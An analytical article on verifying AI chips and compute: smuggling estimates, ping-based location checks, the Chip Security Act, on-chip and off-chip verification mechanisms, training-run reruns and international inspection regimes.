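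US export controls show how easily regulators lose track of chips without a registry. The Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that the bureau has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after they are first exported.

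Chip designers often don't sell directly to the final user. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and any of them can divert it. In a typical case, a shell company imports the chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Erich Grunewald, a compute governance researcher, said in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

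US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can expose a smuggling route, but a device in the packaging can't track the chips once they are unpacked.

The most quoted estimate is that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) attributes this figure only to "one estimate". The article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who mentions statistical models by Epoch AI and CNAS, another think tank. ChinaTalk, which takes many of its chip numbers from Epoch, gives nearly the same figure, so Epoch's model is probably the source, though Tavenner's article doesn't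 confirm this.

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers start from the more than ten smuggling schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed, then estimate how much smuggling went undetected. If the known schemes moved 100,000 chips and half of all smuggling stayed hidden, the total would be 200,000, but it would be a million if 90% stayed hidden. ChinaTalk's range is similarly wide.

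Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. In October 2026, the company called the known diversion "insignificant". At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Huang acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

### Timing a signal

Location verification could reveal some of this smuggling after the chips have left the exporter. The most promising method measures how long a message takes to reach a chip and return. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the landmark checks the signature and the delay.

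Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the round trip takes 20 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 10 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 2,000 kilometers of the landmark. Each millisecond of the round trip adds 100 kilometers to the possible distance. The round trip also includes the time the chip spends signing the number, which makes the circle larger than necessary.

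A circle with a radius of 2,000 kilometers around a landmark in Kuala Lumpur includes part of Hainan, China's southernmost province, so a 20-millisecond answer doesn't prove that the chip is outside China. A 5-millisecond answer does prove it, because it puts the chip within 500 kilometers of the landmark. A cautious regulator would use larger circles, since signals sent by radio or through newer hollow fiber travel at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond. The circle for 20 milliseconds would then have a radius of 3,000 kilometers and include Shenzhen, but a 5-millisecond answer would still rule out China.

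Timing a chip's reply can show that the chip is close to a landmark, because no signal travels faster than light, but it can't show that the chip is far away. A slow reply may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a busy network with a roundabout route, and the owner can also add a delay on purpose. A smuggled chip would fail to give a fast reply, and an investigator would have to find out why.

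Without the secret key, a smuggler could send the chip to China and leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer the landmark. If the chip must sign each answer with its key, that computer would have to forward every message to China and wait for the signature, and the extra distance would cause a detectable delay. This works only if nobody can copy the key out of the chip, because a copied key would let the computer in Malaysia sign the answers itself.

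James Petrie, a compute security expert, told Transformer that Nvidia's recent chips already contain such a key. A small team has demonstrated the method on an H100. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* reports that generalist software engineers built the prototype in a few weeks with off-the-shelf software. The method could therefore, in principle, also work on chips that have already left the United States.

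GPS is much more precise than timing, but its signals don't get through data center walls and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says timing is precise enough for export controls and recommends combining it with a central chip registry. A landmark can't contact a chip that its owner has disconnected, but with a registry the regulator would at least know which chips should have responded and who last had them.

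### The CSET study

In September 2026, CSET published a comparison of the available methods. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen looked at five types: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, timing by landmarks, and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

Each method was judged on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing (which CSET calls ping-based location verification) met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also too inaccurate or too hard to verify.

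The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost-effectiveness of physical inspections and ping-based checks. For each scenario, they modeled each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. Ping-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

The result is plausible because inspectors have to travel to a site for every check, while a landmark can recheck a chip at almost no extra cost. Transformer cites IAPS estimates of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The required firmware update for the chips might cost less than $1 million. Using existing cloud servers, as the H100 demonstration did with Google's, could reduce these costs.

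Such a consistent result across 10 million scenarios is impressive, but they all come from one model, and nobody has yet run ping-based checks against smugglers who had years to prepare. Feldgoise also says that the method has serious limitations. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays several of them:

- CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, so a regulator can't reliably tell neighboring data centers apart.
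- The location doesn't show who is using the chip.
- A well-resourced adversary might make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not.

Locating a chip to within 20 miles is usually enough to tell which country it is in, but not always. For example, only a narrow strait separates Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor. The 20-mile margin is a more serious weakness for a registry of data centers, because an owner could move chips to a secret building across town without the location check detecting it.

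CSET therefore sees inspections as a useful supplement. Inspectors could use a failed ping to decide where to go, then count the chips in the building. The study recommends that the government at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence tool in 2025 to help customers monitor their chips. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out AI chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool lets neoclouds prove the identity and location of their chips, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security can use the records in its audits.

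Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is free. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server data and communication delays to track GPU locations. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a reseller with customers in Malaysia said it would gladly install the tool if this helped customers get approval for their chips.

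The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a tiny fraction of the world's stock. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which chips it includes or what happens to a neocloud that refuses. Other foreign buyers, such as companies that use the chips themselves, don't appear to be covered. Voltgrid News also reports that the signed statements the tool relies on work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The demonstration on an H100 suggests that somewhat older chips could support a basic location check, but Nvidia's tool apparently doesn't offer one for them.

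### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make some form of checking mandatory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight representatives introduced it in the House that month. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the bill covers high-performance chips in two export control categories, and that exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

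On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law. As of December 4, however, it was not law, and the defense bill's final text was still to come. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who leads an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass at up to 65%.

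As drafted, the act allows facility inspections, written assurances from companies or ping-based signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Department of Commerce would choose among them, and its choice may matter more than whether the act passes, because a rule that accepted written assurances would add little to the present system.

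Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version from a House committee in March calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an owner might have time to move chips back before the inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but this is a sensible worry, and the department could address it when it writes the rules. The March version also gives the department a year to introduce the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill.

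#### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." In 2025, industry groups had asked Congress to review the technology before legislating and warned that the rules could be expensive without achieving their purpose. Some critics add that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years.

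Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and a sponsor of the act, gives a different account. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that the company could meet the requirements. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster recalled the reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this" but said the company never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

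The case for feasibility has support beyond Foster's memory. Independent experts told Reuters that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*). The H100 prototype supports their claim, and IAPS has estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months. These are good reasons to think a basic check is possible on recent chips, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would hold up against a state that wanted to defeat it.

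#### Would it drive customers away?

A more difficult objection is that foreign customers may distrust chips that report their location to an American company, and could eventually turn to suppliers such as Huawei. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia replied that they contain no kill switches or back doors. A ping-based check requires neither, and it doesn't expose the data on the chip. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

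This may reassure some customers, but the rules could become stricter. Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a valid license before they could connect. That would do far more against smuggling than a location check, because a stolen chip would be little use without a license. But it would also give foreign customers a much better reason to worry that Washington could turn off their chips.

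### Use, older chips and foreign chips

Even a perfectly accurate location doesn't show what a chip is doing, which has to be checked separately. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A Chinese company that rents the chip remotely doesn't need to smuggle it. The article's broader claim, that tracking is not feasible on a large scale, is less convincing now that a prototype exists and Nvidia plans to require its own tool. But its point about use is correct, and applies equally to a registry.

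The Chip Security Act also has a narrower purpose than a registry for overseeing AI development. The March version covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It doesn't cover chips that never leave the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is located. A registry of large American clusters would need a separate law.

Foreign-made chips may be outside the scheme too. China could keep chips from its own factories off any registry it had not agreed to join, and American law can't make Huawei put a key in its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis, although some of the volunteer training projects have run on consumer cards.

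Older chips are a problem for location checks in particular. A registry can list any chip with a serial number, but someone can copy or remove the label. Inspectors can't reliably identify a chip from a distance if it lacks a protected key, so they would have to examine it in person. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that measuring devices outside the chip might make up for missing security features, but they leave open whether this would work in every case.

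## Verifying what chips compute

Even a chip at a known location can do forbidden work, because most chips that run AI models can also train them. If states banned large training runs and one of them declared that its chips only did inference, the others would need a way to check, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods points out. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

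Engineers have proposed on-chip mechanisms, which a manufacturer builds into the chip or its firmware, and off-chip verification, which uses separate devices attached to the servers. In the table, the operator is the company or state that runs the chips, and the verifier is the regulator or rival state that wants to check on it.

| Design | What it measures | Who holds the keys | What the verifier receives | What remains unproved |
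|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | operations on each chip | chip maker | a FLOP total per chip | which job the operations were for |
| Offline licensing | how much of an allowance is left | the body that signs licenses | requests for new licenses | what the licensed work was |
| Attestation | chip's identity and software | chip maker puts one in each chip | a signed statement | that nobody has copied the key |
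| Guarantee processor | instructions and data entering and leaving the chip | a separate processor in a sealed case | signed claims about the work | that nobody has opened the case |
| Network recorders | traffic in and out of a group of servers | no shared keys; each side trusts its own machines | fingerprints of the data | work that sends nothing over the recorded cables |
| Power meters | electricity use | nobody | power readings | which model, and on what data |
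| Rerunning samples | whether declared work gives the declared result | no keys needed | match or mismatch | work that nobody declared |

### Counters and licenses

Nvidia's H100 already counts its floating-point operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips. According to Ansari, adapting these counters would be the cheapest form of metering, but they were designed for debugging, and an operator can access them through the firmware. Ansari would use them for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, and considers them the weakest option against an adversary. Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* also relies on the chips' own readings, so its method can be only as reliable as those readings.

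James Petrie has proposed a sturdier meter made of thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and controls a piece of circuitry the chip needs. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that blocks this small have enough room for protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage, because smartcard makers have found such protection expensive.

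When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new license. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call this offline licensing. In Petrie's version, the chip generates a random number, the licensing body signs a license for that number, and the chip checks the signature with a public key fixed in its circuits. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old license. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because someone can carry the license to it.

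In a licensing design by the research organization RAND, an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance. A cluster of 30,000 H100s would then perform like 300, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 26 years instead of 96 days. Unlike most of the designs here, licensing would work even at a hidden site. However, the verifier learns only who asked for a license, and a licensed chip can train a forbidden model as easily as a permitted one.

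Whoever holds the signing key could also shut down other countries' data centers by refusing to renew their licenses. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments. Nobody has prototyped this shared control, and Ansari rates it as speculative.

### Attestation and the guarantee processor

Attestation is the most commercially mature of the on-chip mechanisms. Nvidia fuses a private key into each H100 during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware has a valid signature, and it can then sign a report on its own state. A verifier who trusts Nvidia can use the report to confirm that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware.

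The H100 can also run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. In principle, a program there could count a training run's FLOP and sign the total without revealing the model. Ansari lists several obstacles. Researchers have repeatedly broken into SGX, Intel's version of such an environment. The H100's protections were built for cloud customers who share a machine, and don't protect the chip's operation from physical attack. According to the sources Ansari cites, Nvidia's version did not yet support jobs on more than one chip, though the company had suggested adding this in its next generation. Even if that extended protection to the eight chips in a server, it would still fall far short of covering a training run on 30,000 chips.

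Like location checks, attestation fails if someone copies the private key, and MIRI warns that current chip security isn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting it. Ansari is less worried about this for large clusters, because even a state laboratory could open and probe only a few chips, not thousands. Tampering with the design or the factory is a more serious threat, because it could put the same back door in every chip. Attestation is therefore much more useful to an American regulator checking an American company than to China checking the United States.

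O'Gara and colleagues held a workshop on these questions in August 2024, with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They concluded that strong protection against tampering, especially by states, was still an open problem.

The most ambitious on-chip design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits in a sealed case with the AI chip and monitors every instruction and all data entering or leaving the chip. It could add up a run's FLOP without counting any twice, record hashes of the training data, and show that the chip did not perform certain kinds of work. If someone opened the case, the guarantee processor would erase its secrets and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues recommend basing the guarantee processor on open-source designs so that anyone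 can examine the logic.

Putting all the security functions in one processor makes them easier to protect, but a single flaw would then defeat the whole scheme. Ansari also notes that nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's data through another processor would slow the chip down. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules.

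### Recording traffic outside the chip

Off-chip designs try to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* points out that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown how to sabotage a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon. This leaves the chip's layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

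Cankaya would instead record the data going in and out of a group of servers. A splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together, copies the light in each cable to a recorder. The recorder turns each batch of data into a hash, a short string of digits. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash or, in practice, find other data with the same hash. The operator keeps the data, and the verifier receives only the hashes.

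The verifier can later choose hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The operator loads this data into an isolated group of computers inside its own facility, some trusted by the operator and others by the verifier. Both sets of computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the request and compare the new answer with the one the servers originally sent. They then check whether the model was on the permitted list and whether the request broke any rules. The group releases a result only if both sets agree.

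If the operator can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have misdescribed the work, or a machine may have malfunctioned. Both sides therefore need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch. Cankaya warns that the checks won't deter cheaters who can blame every mismatch on a fault, and that the agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every fault as cheating.

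The operator also has to be sure that the recorder isn't spying. A second splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the recorder sends out, and the operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that the copy contains nothing else. Even so, a malicious machine could leak one bit each time it deliberately caused an error, so Cankaya would limit how many errors either side tolerates.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* builds on the same idea and, according to its summary, would put recorders on every data cable between the cluster and the outside world. Cankaya leaves out the much faster network inside the cluster, because recording it would be expensive and could slow the chips down. The servers must then have no other way to communicate. Cankaya proposes guards or cameras to watch who touches the equipment, and sensors to detect suspicious radio signals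 and sound. An inspection agreement would have to specify who may install and guard the devices.

Power meters are much simpler and reveal much less. They can help show that a site is training a model, as in the experiments by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, but not which one. They are mainly useful here as an independent check. If an operator declares 10,000 chips idle but the building draws as much power as it would with all of them working, the recorders have probably missed something.

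### Checking one declared training run

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit adapted an earlier method called proof of learning for regulators. As Ansari describes the proposal, firmware on the chips regularly saves a snapshot of the model's parameters and records its hash. Inspectors later take the logs from a sample of chips and check whether the declared training could have produced them.

Take the earlier example of a model with 1 trillion parameters that 30,000 H100s train for 96 days. Suppose the operator saves a snapshot every hour and sends its hash to the verifier straight away. The run then consists of 2,304 one-hour segments. The check has four steps:

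1. The verifier picks a segment at random. The operator has already committed itself to the hashes, so it can't prepare a special version of that hour.
2. The operator loads the snapshot from the start of the hour, the training text and the code into a trusted cluster, which checks the snapshot against its hash.
3. The cluster repeats the hour of training and compares the new snapshot with the hash from the end of the hour.
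4. The verifier's software examines the text and code for anything the rules forbid, and counts the FLOP.

As with chip inspections, checking 59 random segments gives about a 95% chance of catching an operator who faked 5% of all segments. But each segment takes 30,000 chip-hours to repeat, so a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 74 days for all 59, nearly as long as the original run.

Checking shorter segments takes much less compute. With a snapshot every six minutes, 59 segments take 177,000 chip-hours, which is 0.26% of the original run's compute and about a week on the same 1,000 chips. But more frequent snapshots need more storage. Each snapshot takes up 14 terabytes at 14 bytes per parameter, including the extra numbers that training keeps for each one. Hourly snapshots need 32 petabytes in total, and six-minute snapshots need over 320. If training is exactly repeatable, the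 operator could keep only the hourly snapshots and recreate the others when needed.

The verifier should always check the first snapshot. Otherwise an operator could train a model in secret, present it as the random starting point of the declared run, and pass every later check.

#### Why an honest rerun may not match

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Thousands of chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and training can magnify these small differences.

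The operator can perform additions in a fixed order, or the verifier can accept results that are close enough. The second option is easier for the operator, but the verifier could then accept small changes that the operator made on purpose. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that controls the order of additions and gets identical results from language models on several types of Nvidia chip.

Shavit wanted to run these checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trusted. Cankaya considers it almost impossible for rival nations to agree on such a cluster and would have each side use its own machines. Both mention zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative, which prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. Shavit found them too inefficient for large training runs, and Cankaya thinks they could replace reruns if they mature.

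#### Accounting for the remaining chip time

Reruns can prove that a declared run happened as described, but not that it was the only one, so the verifier also has to account for the site's chip-hours. A site with 40,000 H100s could supply 92 million chip-hours in 96 days. Suppose the declared run used 69 million, and the operator reports another 15 million for serving customers and says the chips were idle for the remaining 8 million. Those 8 million chip-hours would be enough for an undeclared run of more than 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization.

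An operator could also hide work by claiming that the declared run was slower than it was. If the trusted cluster repeats an hour's work with only three-quarters of the declared chip-hours, the operator may have had a quarter of the 69 million chip-hours free for other work, or about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Reruns should therefore measure speed as well as results, and the network recorders and power meters should cover the supposedly idle chips.

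### Permitted models or limited training?

An agreement could allow covered chips to run only models on a permitted list, or it could allow training, with checks that each run stays within a limit. Many verification researchers want to start with the permitted list, an approach usually called inference-only verification. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, also recommends an inference-only demonstration as the first step.

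The main reason is that inference is much easier to rerun. A permitted model doesn't change, so the verifier can record its hash once and check every sample against it. The table compares the two for a model with 1 trillion parameters.

| | Only permitted models | Training within a limit |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | a request with 1 million tokens | six minutes of training |
| Data needed besides the model or training text | about 4 megabytes of text | a 14-terabyte snapshot |
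| Compute to rerun it | 2 × 10^18 FLOP | 4 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Time on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization | 5 seconds | 3 hours |

Because each check takes little compute, the verifier can make many of them. If a site handles 10 million requests a day and 0.1% of its records are false, 3,000 random reruns have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If accidental hardware faults cause a mismatch in one rerun in 100,000, the same checks, run daily, would raise about one false alarm a month.

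Inference-only verification would also cover models that took very little compute to train, since running any model not on the list would break the rule. It could help with heavy use of finished models too, because a sample of requests from 50,000 agents would show whether they were doing office work or searching for security flaws.

Normal inference sends only text, images or video between servers, whereas normal training has to exchange updates to the model. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would therefore remove the fast network between racks and limit traffic on the slower one. At 10 megabytes per second, sending an update for 1 trillion parameters would take more than a day at one byte per parameter, while ordinary training exchanges updates every few seconds.

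Low-communication training weakens this protection, since compressing the update a hundredfold would cut the time to 17 minutes. Reinforcement learning is a harder problem. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that current prototypes of inference verification would probably be ineffective, because much of reinforcement learning is generating answers, which communication limits barely affect. A site could truthfully report that it ran only a permitted model while producing training data for a new one elsewhere.

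This is a strong objection to relying on traffic limits alone. Rerunning requests would help only if the verifier could tell that the answers were meant for training, and a series of programming problems may look much the same whether or not they were. The other site would still need chips, so the scheme depends on how many chips remain outside it. The scheme may also need rules about where large collections of outputs can go.

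Another objection is that an agreement may allow some training. Universities and companies would need places to train small or approved models, and those sites would need checks on training, which are harder than checks on inference. Inference-only verification best fits a pause in frontier training. If governments want to slow training instead, inference-only verification can cover the chips that serve customers while engineers work on checks for training.

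The isolated computers also have to handle the operator's model and its customers' requests. Stealing a whole model through a very slow channel would take years, but the idea behind a better training method might fit in a few sentences. Limiting the speed of a leak therefore protects research secrets less well than it protects the model, so a company may worry more about its secrets.

### What the prototypes have achieved

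The most detailed public results come from Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm that builds parts for network recording and reruns. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* tests whether one server can hash everything on a link that carries 400 gigabits per second. With a 32-core processor, the server kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger. It fell behind with smaller packets, which can arrive at up to 595 million per second. A specialized Nvidia network card did worse, reaching 162 gigabits per second with its built-in hardware.

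This is encouraging, because AI data centers often use large packets to move a lot of data. But every link would need its own server, and the newest links are two to four times as fast as the one in the test. The two quickest methods also use a secret key, and their security may depend on keeping it from the operator. But the operator in Cankaya's system has to recompute the hashes, and would need the key to do so. BLAKE3 doesn't need a key, but it reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets. Amodo Design plans to try programmable chips next.

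Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tests a way to stop servers from secretly storing a partly trained model. The verifier sends a starting number, and the server uses it to generate enough data to fill its whole memory. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. A server that answers correctly must have stored the data, so it has no room for anything else.

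On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the method overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of memory, as well as an attached disk. Amodo Design estimates from tests on larger machines that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks and over 24 hours with them. Wiping the tray once a day without the disks would take up 3% of its working time. Including the disks would leave no time for other work, so they would have to be moved outside the tray.

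Neither test shows that a complete system works. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the summer of 2026, describes a pilot that combines network recorders and reruns on a rack of H200s, but gives no results. The startup Lucid Computing is running a separate test bed with H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat the checks there and publishes its findings, including failures. These findings should be more informative than further speed tests.

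*Fides*, an open-source software project, cites an assessment by Amodo of the engineering work that Plan A needs. Amodo found that most of the tasks had not started or were not on track. The project also simulates a device that hides training steps among ordinary requests. One round of checks catches the device about 46% of the time, and ten rounds catch it more than 99.7% of the time. Because the device's activity is simulated, these results confirm the arithmetic of repeated sampling but provide little evidence about real chips.

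### How soon checks could be ready

Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale, and gave some of them different ratings for different versions:

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | working systems or prototypes exist | cloud records, power monitoring, physical inspection |
| Near-term | needs engineering but no basic research | chip registry, software location checks, attestation for commercial use |
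| Requires research and development | plausible, but no working prototype | metering, proof of training, guarantee processor, off-switches |
| Speculative | only a concept | shared control of training runs by several parties |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are mostly in the lower half of Ansari's ratings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more optimistic and lists the origin of training data among the things verifiers can check now or in the near future. That may be true when an operator cooperates and opens its records, but Ansari's lower rating for proof of training seems more realistic when an operator might forge them.

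Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies started in December 2026, the mechanism would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. New chips could make up most of the world's computing capacity by then, but many chips without the mechanism might still work. Today's stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents is enough for more than 600 clusters of 30,000 each.

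Off-chip devices could arrive much sooner because engineers can attach them to existing servers. Cankaya's design goal is a system that takes weeks or months to deploy and costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors. Ansari's list doesn't include network recorders, so its ratings don't show how close they are to being ready.

Building one device is much easier than equipping every large data center. Cankaya lists several open engineering questions, such as whether the light in a cable is still strong enough after a splitter divides it, and whether factories could make enough recorders in time. Cankaya also considers a shortage of skilled people one of the field's main bottlenecks, although *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that a meeting in May on trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew over 100 researchers and engineers.

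I think a supervised trial of inference-only verification at one cooperative data center is plausible within a year or so, because many of the parts already exist. A system that the United States and China would both rely on will probably take much longer, because it has to withstand years of determined attempts to break it.

Such a system would close several gaps at the sites it covered. For instance, an operator could no longer hide a military project among declared customer work, and each part of a split training run would leave its own record. But network recorders and reruns can't detect anything at an undeclared site. Only licensing would restrict chips there, and only if the chips had the licensing mechanism.

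Plan A, as summarized by Rodriguez and Cox, estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centers that states could declare, and that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. If the 99% figure is right and every such site joined, the remaining 1% would still be about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Gathered in one place, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two weeks.

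## International inspection

Network recorders and power meters only help where a state lets someone install them, and no state is currently required to allow this. Keeping an AI data center secret does not break international law either. A treaty could oblige its members to declare their sites and chips, admit inspectors to those sites, and accept visits to other places that a rival finds suspicious. Hiding a data center would then violate the treaty, so inspectors who found 30,000 chips in an undeclared building would not have to work out what the chips had computed to establish a violation.

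### Declaring sites and chips

Inspection starts from a baseline declaration, in which each member lists the sites and AI chips it has as of an agreed date. A useful declaration would give every site's address, owner and power supply, and the identity of each AI chip there. It would also cover chips in warehouses, in transit and at factories. Other members could compare the declaration with production records, chip registries and satellite images.

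An honest baseline for China would have to include hundreds of thousands of chips smuggled in against US law. Chinese companies would be unlikely to list them if the US could use the list to punish their suppliers, so the treaty might need an amnesty.

Trade records would reveal only a few of these chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, the price of roughly 430 H100s. The most quoted estimate of smuggling is about a thousand times as large. C4ADS also describes Megaspeed, reportedly Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, whose ownership is hard to trace. Because of companies like Megaspeed, the treaty has to specify which country declares the chips. The simplest rule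 is for each country to declare the chips located there, whoever owns them.

### Counting chips at a declared site

Inspectors can start counting chips without any new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that they visit data centers, count the chips and set up security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. At a large site, they would check a random sample instead of every chip.

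Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, and its owner has secretly moved 100 of them (1%) and replaced them with broken chips that carry copied labels. As with spot checks on a registry, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, because the chance that all 300 land on genuine chips is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Since the labels would look right, the inspectors would have to make each chip they check prove its identity or do a calculation.

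The 300 chips should be in different servers, because an owner would probably swap whole servers, which hold eight chips each. If the inspectors saved time by checking every chip in 38 random servers, they would still check about 300 chips, but the chance of finding a fake would fall to about 32%.

The number of chips inspectors need to check depends on the share the owner has swapped, and hardly at all on the size of the site. At a site with a million chips, 300 checks are still enough to detect a 1% swap. But 1% is 10,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 290 days. To have the same chance of catching an owner who had swapped only 1,000 chips, the inspectors would need about 3,000 checks.

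Sampling declared chips can't reveal a site that is missing from the declaration. If a state declares a million chips at 20 sites and hides another 30,000 at a 21st, inspectors could check every declared chip and find nothing wrong. Visiting buildings at random wouldn't help much either. If the hidden site is one building among a million, 300 visits have a 0.03% chance of including it. The inspectors need a clue from outside the declaration, such as a gap in factory records or a tip from an employee.

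### Monitoring a site between counts

A count shows where the chips are on one day, and the owner could move some of them out the next day. How much this matters depends on the treaty's limit. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, a count every three months would probably interrupt a forbidden run on 10,000 H100s. If it is 10^24 FLOP, the same chips can exceed it in less than three days. Inspectors could not count that often, so they would have to monitor the site continuously with cameras, seals on the server racks and guards at the exits.

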